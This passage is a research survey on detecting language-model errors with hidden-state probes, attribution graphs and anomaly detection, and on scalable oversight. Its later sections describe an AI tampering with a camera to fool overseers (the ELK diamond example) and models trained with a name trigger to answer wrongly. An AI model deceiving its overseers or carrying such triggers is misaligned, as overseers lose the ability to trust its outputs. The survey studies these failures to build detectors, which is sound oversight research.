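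The studies also used the outputs differently. PARALLAX tested each output score separately, while Li and colleagues trained a combination of scores on the same graded answers as the probe. Part of a probe's usual lead over confidence may come from training on graded answers, since the confidence scores it is compared with get no such training.

### Errors in code

Programming problems are a convenient test because a computer can grade the answers. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start with partly masked text and fill in or revise many positions at once instead of writing one token at a time. Each model attempted the same problems several times, and an attempt counted as correct if it passed the problem's tests.

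Miglani and colleagues used a probe simpler than logistic regression. It subtracts the average hidden state of failing attempts from that of passing ones, then scores a new attempt by how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so the probe could not score well by detecting which problems were harder. They also made tiny changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and tested whether the probe could separate the versions that passed from those that failed. It reached AUROCs of 0.670 and 0.692 on two benchmarks, and programming style would not easily explain these results.

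The hidden states therefore seem to contain information about correctness, but so does the models' confidence. For DiffuCoder, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.842 and that of average token entropy was 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes token by token, the probe's AUROC was 0.677 and that of the program's probability was 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison uses only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and the probe's score may be inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same attempts on which they reported the score. Token entropy required no graded programs or choice of layer, so on this evidence it would be the more sensible detector.

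## Locating errors inside a chain of reasoning

A detector can correctly flag a long solution as wrong without showing which step went wrong, or why. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models judge the individual steps of AI agents that use software tools. The strongest judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. One early mistake can cause several later ones, which may make the source hard to find even when it is easy to notice that something is wrong.

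Warning signs can also appear before the model makes a mistake. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that used only the hidden states of the first step predicted whether the final answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.787 (95% interval 0.634 to 0.840). A classifier that used only the words of that step scored 0.197 lower, and a probe on the last step's hidden states scored 0.754. A warning this early probably means that the problem is hard for the model or that the attempt has started badly, but it doesn't show where a later step goes wrong.

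### Three kinds of failure

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can distinguish different kinds of failure and find the step responsible. The study used two reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, which have 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, almost always four times each. About 20% of the 4B model's attempts and 17% of the 8B model's ended in a wrong answer.

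A trace is the reasoning from one attempt. The researchers divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. They then went back to several points in every wrong trace and had the model continue from each point 8 or 16 times. Let *p*ₜ be the share of continuations after step *t* that reach the correct answer, where *t* = 0 means starting again from the problem alone. The best share at step *t* or later is

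*b*ₜ = max(*p*ₜ, *p*ₜ₊₁, …, *p*₍T₎)

where *T* is the last step. A trace is a capability gap if *b*₀ is 0.1 or less, which means that the model almost never succeeds from any point. It is a near miss if *b*ₜ stays above 0.1 to the last step, so that the model could still have reached the right answer at the end. In the remaining traces, *b*ₜ starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through. These traces were lost at one step, the fatal step.

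The table shows an invented example of each type, with eight continuations from every second step.

| Type | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |
| Near miss | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Lost at one step | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 0/8 | 0/8 |

In the near miss and the lost trace, no continuation from step 2 succeeds, but some from step 4 do, so both traces were still recoverable at step 2. The definition therefore uses the best later share. The fatal step of the lost trace is step 6, although the trace may have become unrecoverable at step 5, which nobody tested.

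For the 8B model, 53% of wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% were lost at one step, and 9% were near misses. A second attempt may fix a near miss, and restarting from before the step where a trace was lost may fix that trace, but a capability gap probably needs a stronger model or a person.

The fatal step may not be the first false statement, because a model can make a sign error and correct it two steps later. A continuation that reaches the right answer counts as a success even if its argument is invalid. A capability gap means only that hardly any of the sampled continuations succeeded, so a much larger sample might include a solution.

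Counting successes requires knowing the correct answer, so this procedure can't locate errors in reasoning about unlabelled problems. A probe trained on its results could be used for those problems if the hidden states contain the necessary information.

### What the correctness probe misses

The study's main probe is a small transformer that reads hidden states from two layers, step by step, and is trained on whether the final answer was right. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier using eleven text features, such as sentence length and how often the model checks its work or backtracks, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful improvement. Combining the probe's score with the text features raised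 the AUROC only slightly, to about 0.815 and 0.813, so the probe seems to capture nearly everything useful in those features.

The next table shows how often the probe missed each type of failure. A miss means the probe gave a wrong trace at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

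The miss rates are high partly because the cutoff is a 50% chance of being right. More than 80% of the 8B model's traces were right, so a calibrated probe seldom scores a trace below that, and a higher cutoff would catch more errors. The gap in miss rates between lost traces and near misses is more informative. After the researchers accounted for trace length, problem difficulty, answer position and the best chance of success at the start, the 8B probe still missed lost traces 12.5 percentage points more often. For the 4B model the gap was only 3.7 points, below the eight-point minimum they had set for a meaningful effect.

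A plausible explanation is that the model's answer is still uncertain at the end of a near miss, since some continuations reach the right answer, and the probe can detect this uncertainty. In a lost trace, the wrong answer may already be fixed. If so, the probe has much the same weakness as semantic entropy, which misses errors that a model repeats consistently.

This pattern depends on the probe as well as the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same layers, but used the continuations' success rates as its targets for wrong traces. For the 8B model, the first probe gave a randomly chosen lost trace a better score than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. The second probe did so only 40% of the time, which reverses the order. The reversal isn't very surprising, because near misses by definition have higher success rates at the end. The two probes also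 processed and weighted the steps differently, so the targets may not be the only cause. A low score from a correctness probe can't be taken as a diagnosis, because its meaning depends on the probe's training.

### Finding the fatal step

The researchers trained a probe to pick out the fatal step from a whole finished trace, using 8,971 traces with known fatal steps. They compared it with a rule that ignores the content and picks a point a fixed fraction of the way through. This rule is more accurate than one might expect because fatal steps tend to come late. The median fatal step was 70% of the way through a trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model.

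On 2,289 new traces from the 4B model, the probe came within two steps of the fatal step 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The researchers trained the probe ten times, and no version beat the rule. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), but the gain from a second group of five, trained with different weights on the failure types, could be due to chance. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that predicts success rates. It found 42.9% of fatal steps, while the rule found 50.3%.

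The negative result applies to these probes and these labels. Because of a processing error, the hidden states came from positions somewhat earlier than intended, and for about half of the traces the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy. When the researchers labelled 815 of the lost traces again with a different number of continuations, 84 changed type. They suspect that the label noise matters more than the position error, since the averaged probes did detect something beyond length.

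A probe that runs while the model is still writing also has a harder time telling whether a step is fatal. That depends on *b*ₜ, which includes success rates at later points in the trace, and the model may not have determined those yet.

A simulated search using fresh continuations landed within two steps of the fatal one 80.4% of the time, checking an average of 6.6 points per trace. This is much higher than the probe's figure, but the two aren't comparable because the search used the same success rates that defined the fatal steps. Like the original procedure, the search also needs the correct answer.

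#### Locating the first mistake that people marked

Human labels avoid the noise of sampled continuations, but they mark a different thing, the first step that is wrong in itself. *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo, 2026) used such labels to test four detectors on solutions by seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each detector's score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions in which it flags nothing and the share of wrong solutions in which its first flag falls exactly on the first mistake. A detector that left half of the correct solutions unflagged and located the first mistake in 27% of the wrong ones would score 0.35.

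Kim and colleagues also tested a new signal called curvature, which compares attention on each connection between tokens with attention on neighbouring connections. They expected it to reveal weak links in the flow of information.

| Detector | Score | Score with curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on statistics of attention | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Logistic regression on the step's last hidden state | 0.183 | 0.191 |
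| Small neural network on the same hidden state | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| ReProbe, a transformer on every hidden state in the step | 0.293 | 0.347 |

Curvature helped ReProbe most, and it added only 18% to the time the language model takes to process the text. Still, no detector did better than the one in the example, which flagged half of the correct solutions and located about a quarter of the mistakes. This supports the conclusion that locating errors is hard for probes even with better labels.

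### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Even a probe that identified the step containing the error would not explain why the model made it. To explain the error, researchers need to describe the model's computation in terms of parts that people can understand.

Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. An MLP is hard to interpret because most of its activations respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few active features at a time. For an input vector *x*, it computes

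*f* = TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

output = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

where TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. The transcoders that Meta researchers trained for Llama 3.1 8B turn 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features, of which only 128 are active at a time. Ideally each feature responds to something recognisable, such as multiplication.

Subhnil and colleagues used transcoder features to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from problems on which a trace went wrong at one step, which their main probe couldn't do. For the 8B model, a classifier on the features of one wrong trace had an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.646 for the same kind of classifier on hidden states and 0.666 for the best of twelve classifiers that used only text, token probabilities and facts about the problem. For the 4B model, the transcoder classifier's AUROC was 0.049 higher than that of the best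 of the twelve. The features therefore contain some information about why an attempt failed, but using them this way requires already knowing that the answer is wrong.

An attribution graph shows how features influenced each other during one computation. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. To measure influence, the method holds attention at the values it had when the model ran. The effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

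influence of *i* on *j* = *a*ᵢ*g*ᵢⱼ

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of feature *i* and *g*ᵢⱼ is the change in feature *j*'s input for each unit of *a*ᵢ. Suppose a multiplication feature has two inputs. A feature for "7 ×" has an activation of 2 and contributes 0.4 per unit, while a feature for an unfinished parenthesis has an activation of 3 and contributes −0.2 per unit. Their influences are 0.8 and −0.6, which leaves 0.2 in favour of multiplying. If the model had barely registered the parenthesis, the total would be much higher, and it might multiply too early.

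### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, turned attribution graphs into an error detector. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. Replace every MLP in the model with a transcoder.
2. At the last token of a reasoning step, trace influence backward from the most likely next tokens, through the active features, to the input.
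3. Prune the graph to the nodes and connections that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and summarise it in a fixed list of numbers, such as the number of active features, their average activation, how many come from each layer, and the shortest path from input to output.
4. Give these numbers to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which learns from steps marked right or wrong.

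The researchers tested CRV on Llama 3.1 8B with three tasks: arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions such as "not (True or False)", and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The baselines included softmax scores, measures of how hidden states change between layers, and two probes. The table gives AUROC and average precision. The chance level for average precision is the share of steps that are wrong.

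| Task | Steps that are wrong | AUROC, best baseline | AUROC, CRV | Average precision, best baseline | Average precision, CRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.056 | 0.289 |
| Boolean | 0.2% | 0.588 | 0.759 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 0.626 | 0.702 | 0.108 | 0.143 |

CRV's lead is large on arithmetic and modest on GSM8K, the most realistic of the three tasks.

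The AUROC of 0.925 makes CRV look more useful than it would be, because wrong steps are rare. To catch 95% of the errors in arithmetic, CRV must also flag 37% of the correct steps. Among 10,000 steps, about 120 are wrong. CRV would catch 114 of them and raise about 3,660 false alarms, so only 3% of its flags would be right. On the Boolean task, the same detection rate would mean 19 real errors and some 7,900 false alarms, which is little better than flagging steps at random. A threshold that catches fewer errors would also raise fewer false alarms, but with an average precision of 0.289 on arithmetic, most flags would typically still be wrong.

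#### What the classifier may be using

CRV's inputs include ordinary confidence scores, because its summary of each graph contains the probability of the most likely next token and the entropy. When Zhao and colleagues removed the group of numbers containing these scores, the AUROC on arithmetic fell from 0.925 to 0.896. It fell to 0.883 when they instead removed the activation and influence statistics, and to 0.909 when they removed the measures of the graph's shape. The graph's shape therefore seems to matter less than how active and influential its features are.

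CRV examines the model after it writes the step. When the researchers built the graph just before the step instead, the AUROC on arithmetic was 0.860. Some of CRV's success may therefore come from how the model processes a mistake it has already written. This processing is useful for detecting the mistake but doesn't explain how it arose.

The probes in this comparison were surprisingly weak, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.56. On two of the three tasks, they did best on the layer that only encodes the input words, before any reasoning takes place. Since probes have done much better in other studies, CRV's lead over these probes is poor evidence that graphs contain more information than hidden states do. None of the baselines used the step's position or the length of the text before it, although a rule based on length matched the probes at finding fatal steps.

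#### Transfer between tasks

A classifier trained on one task often failed on another. The table gives AUROCs.

| Tested on | Best baseline | CRV trained on arithmetic | CRV trained on Boolean | CRV trained on GSM8K | CRV trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 | 0.696 | 0.551 | 0.905 |
| Boolean | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.759 | 0.458 | 0.652 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.570 | 0.444 | 0.702 | 0.706 |

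A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.570 on GSM8K, lower than the energy score, which needs no training. This is discouraging because word problems consist largely of arithmetic. Joint training recovered almost all of the lost performance on arithmetic and GSM8K, but less than half of it on the Boolean task. A single classifier can apparently learn several patterns of error at once, but joint training does not help with tasks that have no labels, since it uses labelled steps from every task in the test.

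#### Repairing a calculation

In one experiment, the researchers tried to correct an error by changing a single feature. Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 to get 98 and added 7 last, which gave 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. In the graph, the researchers found a highly active feature in the last layer associated with multiplying. They went back to the point just before the error, set this feature to zero and let the model continue. It then added 7 to 14 to get 21 and multiplied by 7 to get the correct answer, 147.

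The repair shows that the feature made a difference in this calculation, because the model made the error with the feature active and avoided it when the feature was off. A probe's AUROC cannot establish this. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Subhnil and colleagues moved hidden states along their probe's direction and did not consistently improve accuracy, so a signal can predict errors without being a cause that anyone can use to fix them.

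The repair doesn't show why the model ignored the parentheses. A feature in the last layer affects the choice of the next word almost directly, so switching it off may simply have stopped the model from writing "Multiply" and left "Add" as the next most likely word. The researchers also knew what kind of feature to suspect because they knew the right order of operations.

Zhao and colleagues describe a second repair, in which strengthening a multiplication feature led the model to read a minus sign before a parenthesis correctly. They don't report how often such changes succeed or spoil correct calculations, or whether changing an unrelated feature would have worked too. The two successes show that targeted repair is possible, but not that CRV's error patterns generally identify the causes of errors.

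#### Cost, the substitute model and the labels

CRV takes far too much compute for routine use, and the CRV paper presents it as a scientific instrument. Training the transcoders took 10 billion tokens and 32 high-end graphics processors, and every reasoning step needs its own graph. A calculator would check the arithmetic and Boolean tasks perfectly with almost no computation.

The graph also describes a substitute for the model, because transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace. The public Qwen3 transcoders that Subhnil and colleagues used captured between 34% and 56% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs at the layers they studied. Llama's transcoders may be better or worse. The method takes attention as given, so a graph can't explain why the model attended to the wrong number.

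The labels come partly from another model, Llama 3.3 70B, acting as a judge. For arithmetic and Boolean steps, the researchers kept only labels on which the judge and an automatic check agreed, which makes the labels cleaner but probably removes some of the harder cases. For GSM8K, they relied on the judge, which saw the correct final answer. In a test on about 700 arithmetic and Boolean steps, the judge agreed with people on 84.1%, and people agreed with each other on 87.3%. Much of this agreement would occur by chance because most steps are right. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.26 between the judge and people and 0.42 between people. Most of the disagreements were about steps after the first error. The final data leaves those steps out, so its labels should be better than those in the test.

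### Attribution graphs for code

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to programs written by Gemma 2 2B, treating each line as a step. Their graphs include error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They reasoned that a line might be unreliable if a large share of the influence on it comes from these nodes. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong lines.

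| Language | Best baseline | CodeCircuit, same language | CodeCircuit, best result from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.514 | 0.799 | 0.554 |
| Java | 0.575 | 0.681 | 0.622 |
| C++ | 0.591 | 0.722 | 0.593 |

Transfer between the programming languages is weak, although He and colleagues describe it as robust. Most of the advantage disappears even though the programs solve the same tasks in all three languages and differ only in syntax.

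The results within each language are also hard to interpret because of how the researchers obtained their labels. They had GPT-4o mark the lines of each program and told it to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong. A detector can therefore score well by recognising that a line comes late in a program, even if it cannot locate the error. The graph summaries probably contain information about position, because one of them is the total number of active features, which tends to grow with the amount of text. CodeCircuit's AUROC also rose from about 0.80 to almost 0.92 as programs got longer, as one would expect if position were part of the signal. A baseline that used only the line number would have shown how well position alone predicts the labels. All the baselines were untrained scores, whereas CodeCircuit was trained on marked lines.

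As in the arithmetic study, the researchers repaired an error by suppressing one feature. The model was writing a binary search, which finds a number by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. It had set the upper limit to the midpoint instead of one below it, so the loop could run forever. When the researchers switched off a feature in the middle layers, the model wrote the correct line. This feature was further from the output than the multiplication feature in Llama, so the change is less likely to have merely blocked a particular word. But the researchers are interpreting the feature when they describe it as a habit of "greedy matching", and they give no success rate either.

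Cost limited this study as well. The researchers skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, which excludes most real programs.

### Wrong answers despite the right documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and give them to a language model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may still answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution graphs to study such failures in Llama 3 8B, on questions that require facts from several passages. The graphs combine all the features at each token, so they show how much the tokens of the question, passages and answer influenced one another.

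Graphs for right answers had longer paths and more connections than graphs for wrong answers, and their influence was spread over many tokens rather than dominated by a few. For wrong answers, the question's tokens also influenced each other less in the early layers, and there was more influence between the question and the parts of the answer that came from the passages. The researchers conclude that the model had matched the wording of the passages before properly processing the question. That is a reasonable reading, but a harder question could also produce both a shallower graph and a wrong answer.

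A classifier trained on 500 of these graphs per question set was 11.53% more accurate on average than asking the model whether its answer was right. The 11.53% may be a relative improvement, since the researchers describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% elsewhere as 9%. The baseline was also weak because it accepted an answer whenever "Yes" was more probable than "No". A model that nearly always gives "Yes" the higher probability would score badly even if its probabilities ranked the answers well. The test set was balanced so that half the answers were wrong, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The classifier judges the whole answer, so it does not locate the mistake in the reasoning.

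Guo and colleagues then tried to change the pattern. In the early layers, they increased attention among the question's tokens by 50% and halved attention to the passages. In the later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions with both useful and distracting passages. This is better evidence of a cause than a single repaired calculation, because it includes failures as well as successes. But they seem to have found the pattern on the same 667 questions, and they did not test whether other changes to attention would have helped as much. They also applied the change to every question, so the gain didn't require knowing which answers were wrong.

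## From tasks people can check to tasks they cannot

All the trained detectors in the earlier sections learned from answers that a person or a program could check. A capable model may also do work that its users can't check, and they still have to decide whether to rely on it. Supervising such work is the oversight problem. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep up with increasingly capable models.

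### Proof checkers and faulty answer keys

Some work is easy to check even though nobody can read it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, among the important open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved. OpenAI released that solution in September 2026 with a formal proof. A computer can check every step of such a proof, even if it is too long for anyone to read. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians have in mind, but they don't have to follow the argument. The checker provides the label that an error detector would have to predict, so a probe would add nothing.

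Most work has no such checker. No program can confirm that a summary of 10,000 documents left out nothing important, or that a policy will have the effects a model predicts. A detector would be most useful for this kind of work, but researchers can't test one on it.

Expert answers are the usual substitute for a checker, but they can be wrong too. To test AI agents, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists who had worked out the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 right. The researchers had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and the model's answers turned out to be right in all these cases. Two problems also left conventions unstated,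 so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

This kind of review finds errors in the key only where the model's answer differs from it. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the key and the model's answer could contain the same mistake.

Mistakes in an answer key can make a good detector score badly. Suppose a model gets one of 50 problems wrong, and four of its correct answers are marked wrong because of mistakes in the key. A perfect detector would give the real error the highest score, but it would score the other four about the same as the remaining 45, so its measured AUROC would be about 0.6. If a detector were trained on this key, four of the five answers labeled as errors would actually be correct. The problem gets worse as models improve, because real errors become rarer while mistakes in the key do not.

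### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to describe a deeper problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes a possible series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. Latent knowledge is information like this, which the model uses in its computation but doesn't show in its output.

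An obvious remedy is to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People supply the correct answers for simple scenes that they fully understand, and hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in scenes they don't. A reporter is much like a probe, and training could produce either of two kinds:

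- A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

In simple scenes, a person watching the video reaches the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong, the direct translator's answers don't match those 20 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 and so has a lower training loss.

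A probe trained on graded answers could fail in the same way. If graders tend to accept answers that sound expert, the probe can match their grades by detecting expert-sounding text. On questions that graders can't judge, it would then classify expert-sounding answers as correct even when they are wrong.

Christiano and colleagues look for strategies that work even in the worst case, so their example shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is. Even a linear probe could fail this way. A language model trained on human writing may already represent what people tend to believe, so the probe could read those beliefs from a weighted sum of activations without having to simulate a person. Whether the truth or human opinion is easier to read from the activations is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models and topics.

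There is better evidence that a model's activations can contain information that its answers don't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether conclusions followed from given premises. The model answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of at least 0.90 on each of 30 logical structures it had not seen in training. It scored 0.897 on false conclusions made from the same words as the true ones, so it wasn't just recognising vocabulary. The model's output may still have contained some information about validity, since the probability of "yes" could have varied between trials. The researchers could train the probe and confirm that it worked because they knew which conclusions were valid.

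### Quirky models

When people can't grade a model's answers to hard questions, they can fit a detector on easy questions and apply it to the hard ones. To test this strategy, researchers need hard questions whose answers they know but hide from the detector. They also need a model that answers incorrectly even though it has the information to answer correctly.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such models by deliberately training them to make errors. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appears.

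| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the result is the true sum with its first digit raised by one |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is greater than zero |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |

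When Bob's name is in the prompt, the model should accept 37 + 15 = 62 and reject 37 + 15 = 52. It should also correctly reject 37 + 15 = 90, so Bob isn't always wrong.

The researchers ranked each set of questions by difficulty, for example by the size of the numbers or the obscurity of the city. They called the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. The main test had three steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the model's activations for Alice's easy questions, using the correct answers as labels.
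2. Choose a layer using only Alice's easy questions. The rule is to take the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5 by at least 95% as much as it does at the best layer.
3. Apply the probe to Bob's hard questions and compare its scores with the correct answers.

This probe predicts whether a statement is true, not whether the model's answer is right. Flagging answers that contradict its predictions turns it into an error detector.

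To measure success, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. Both use the last layer. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe was a logistic regression on contrast pairs, the activations from two versions of each prompt that end in different possible answers. It reached 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When difficulty did not change between training and testing, the best method recovered 89%.

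Most of the shortfall on hard questions seems to come from the change of questions and context, because the activations still contained the information. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own contexts reached 0.862, almost the same as in Alice's contexts, but training it requires labels for the hard questions.

The best method recovered 92% of the gap on the hemispheres task but only 40% on science questions. On capitals and book authors, the models had barely learned Bob's rule, so the floor and ceiling were too close for the measure to mean much. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent network that doesn't use attention. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again worked on Bob's hard ones, with AUROCs above 0.70.

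#### What the probe could have learned instead

In Alice's contexts, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe trained there could learn to detect either the truth or the model's upcoming output. In Bob's contexts, probes in the middle layers mostly still followed the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. The rule for choosing a layer avoids most of these failures. Mallen and colleagues proposed it partly because they had seen middle layers work better in these experiments, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

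*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines the same ambiguity in a model trained with rewards. For comparison, it uses a probe trained partly on correctly labelled examples from contexts where the model deceives. Such examples can help distinguish what is true from what the model outputs, but to label them, someone has to recognise the deception and know the right answers.

The experiment with quirky models is good evidence that a probe can follow the truth when a model's output departs from it. Bob's rule affected the model's output, and the probe never saw that rule's answers during training. But the experiment doesn't test for a human simulator, because the training labels were correct and no human grader held mistaken beliefs that the probe could have learned to predict. It therefore provides little evidence about a probe whose labels come from people who can be fooled.

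The planted errors are also unusually simple. Each model has one faulty rule and one clear trigger, and it learned the correct answers alongside the wrong ones. That training may have made the truth easier to find in the activations than in a model whose errors were not planted.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A detector could check whether the model reached its answer in the usual way, instead of reading the correct answer from the activations. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022. In the vault example, the predicted video normally shows a diamond because light reflects from a diamond that stays in place. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer holds. The proposal is to use cases that people trust to find that explanation in the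 model's weights, then test whether it accounts for each new prediction.

This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary one abnormally. But the Alignment Research Center had no adequate formal definition of an explanation and thought finding explanations in a large model might be impossible.

Mallen and colleagues tested a much simpler version. They trained a probe at every layer, combined each question's probe outputs into one vector, and fitted a Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions. A question's error score was the Mahalanobis distance of its vector from the Gaussian's centre. The best versions, trained only on Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

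That figure doesn't measure how well the detector finds wrong answers, because every question with Bob's name counted as an anomaly, even if the model answered it correctly. The detector could also have succeeded just by recognising the name.

#### Harder tests

EleutherAI, which created the quirky models, later made the task harder. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted questions used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used the other 12 and 12 Bob-like names. On Mistral 7B, this made detection worse or no better on every set of questions except modular addition.

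EleutherAI reported an average AUROC of 0.871 on Mistral for the Mahalanobis distance computed directly from the activations. Another score, quantum entropy, reached 0.936. It also uses the unlabelled test questions, and gives extra weight to the direction in which they vary most compared with the trusted ones. Because quantum entropy requires a batch of suspicious cases, it can't catch the first anomaly as it happens.

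The quantum entropy score had an AUROC of 0.964 on questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, and 0.926 where they agree. It therefore flagged Bob's right answers almost as readily as his wrong ones. This could be useful for finding right answers that came from a faulty rule, but as an error detector the score would raise many false alarms.

The same score averaged only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. Outside arithmetic, the average was below 0.8 on every set of questions and close to chance on many. On some of these sets, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect. But detection was also poor on city populations and the sentiment of reviews, where Llama had learned Bob's rules.

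EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that detection depended on how far apart the average activations for the two kinds of context were, relative to the overall variation. The averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. This measure helps explain the results, but nobody could use it to predict whether a detector will work, because computing it requires knowing which cases are anomalous. EleutherAI also tried features from sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using a small number of active features. It got similar results and then gave the work a lower priority.

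Most of these detectors measure whether activations are unusual, which is different from testing an explanation. Attribution patching is somewhat closer to the original proposal, because it estimates how much the model's answer would change if certain activations were different. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no method based on it consistently beat those that used activations alone. The original proposal therefore remains largely untested. These simpler detectors work on some tasks and fail on others, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that they may be useful when the stakes are low.

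### Transfer between tasks

The quirky probes had to transfer to harder questions of the same kind. A detector for work that nobody can grade may also have to transfer to a different kind of task. This would be easy if all tasks shared one truth direction, a single weighted sum of activations that separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions to train probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. The probes transferred well among three sets that test factual recall, but mostly failed to transfer between these and questions in mathematics or biology.

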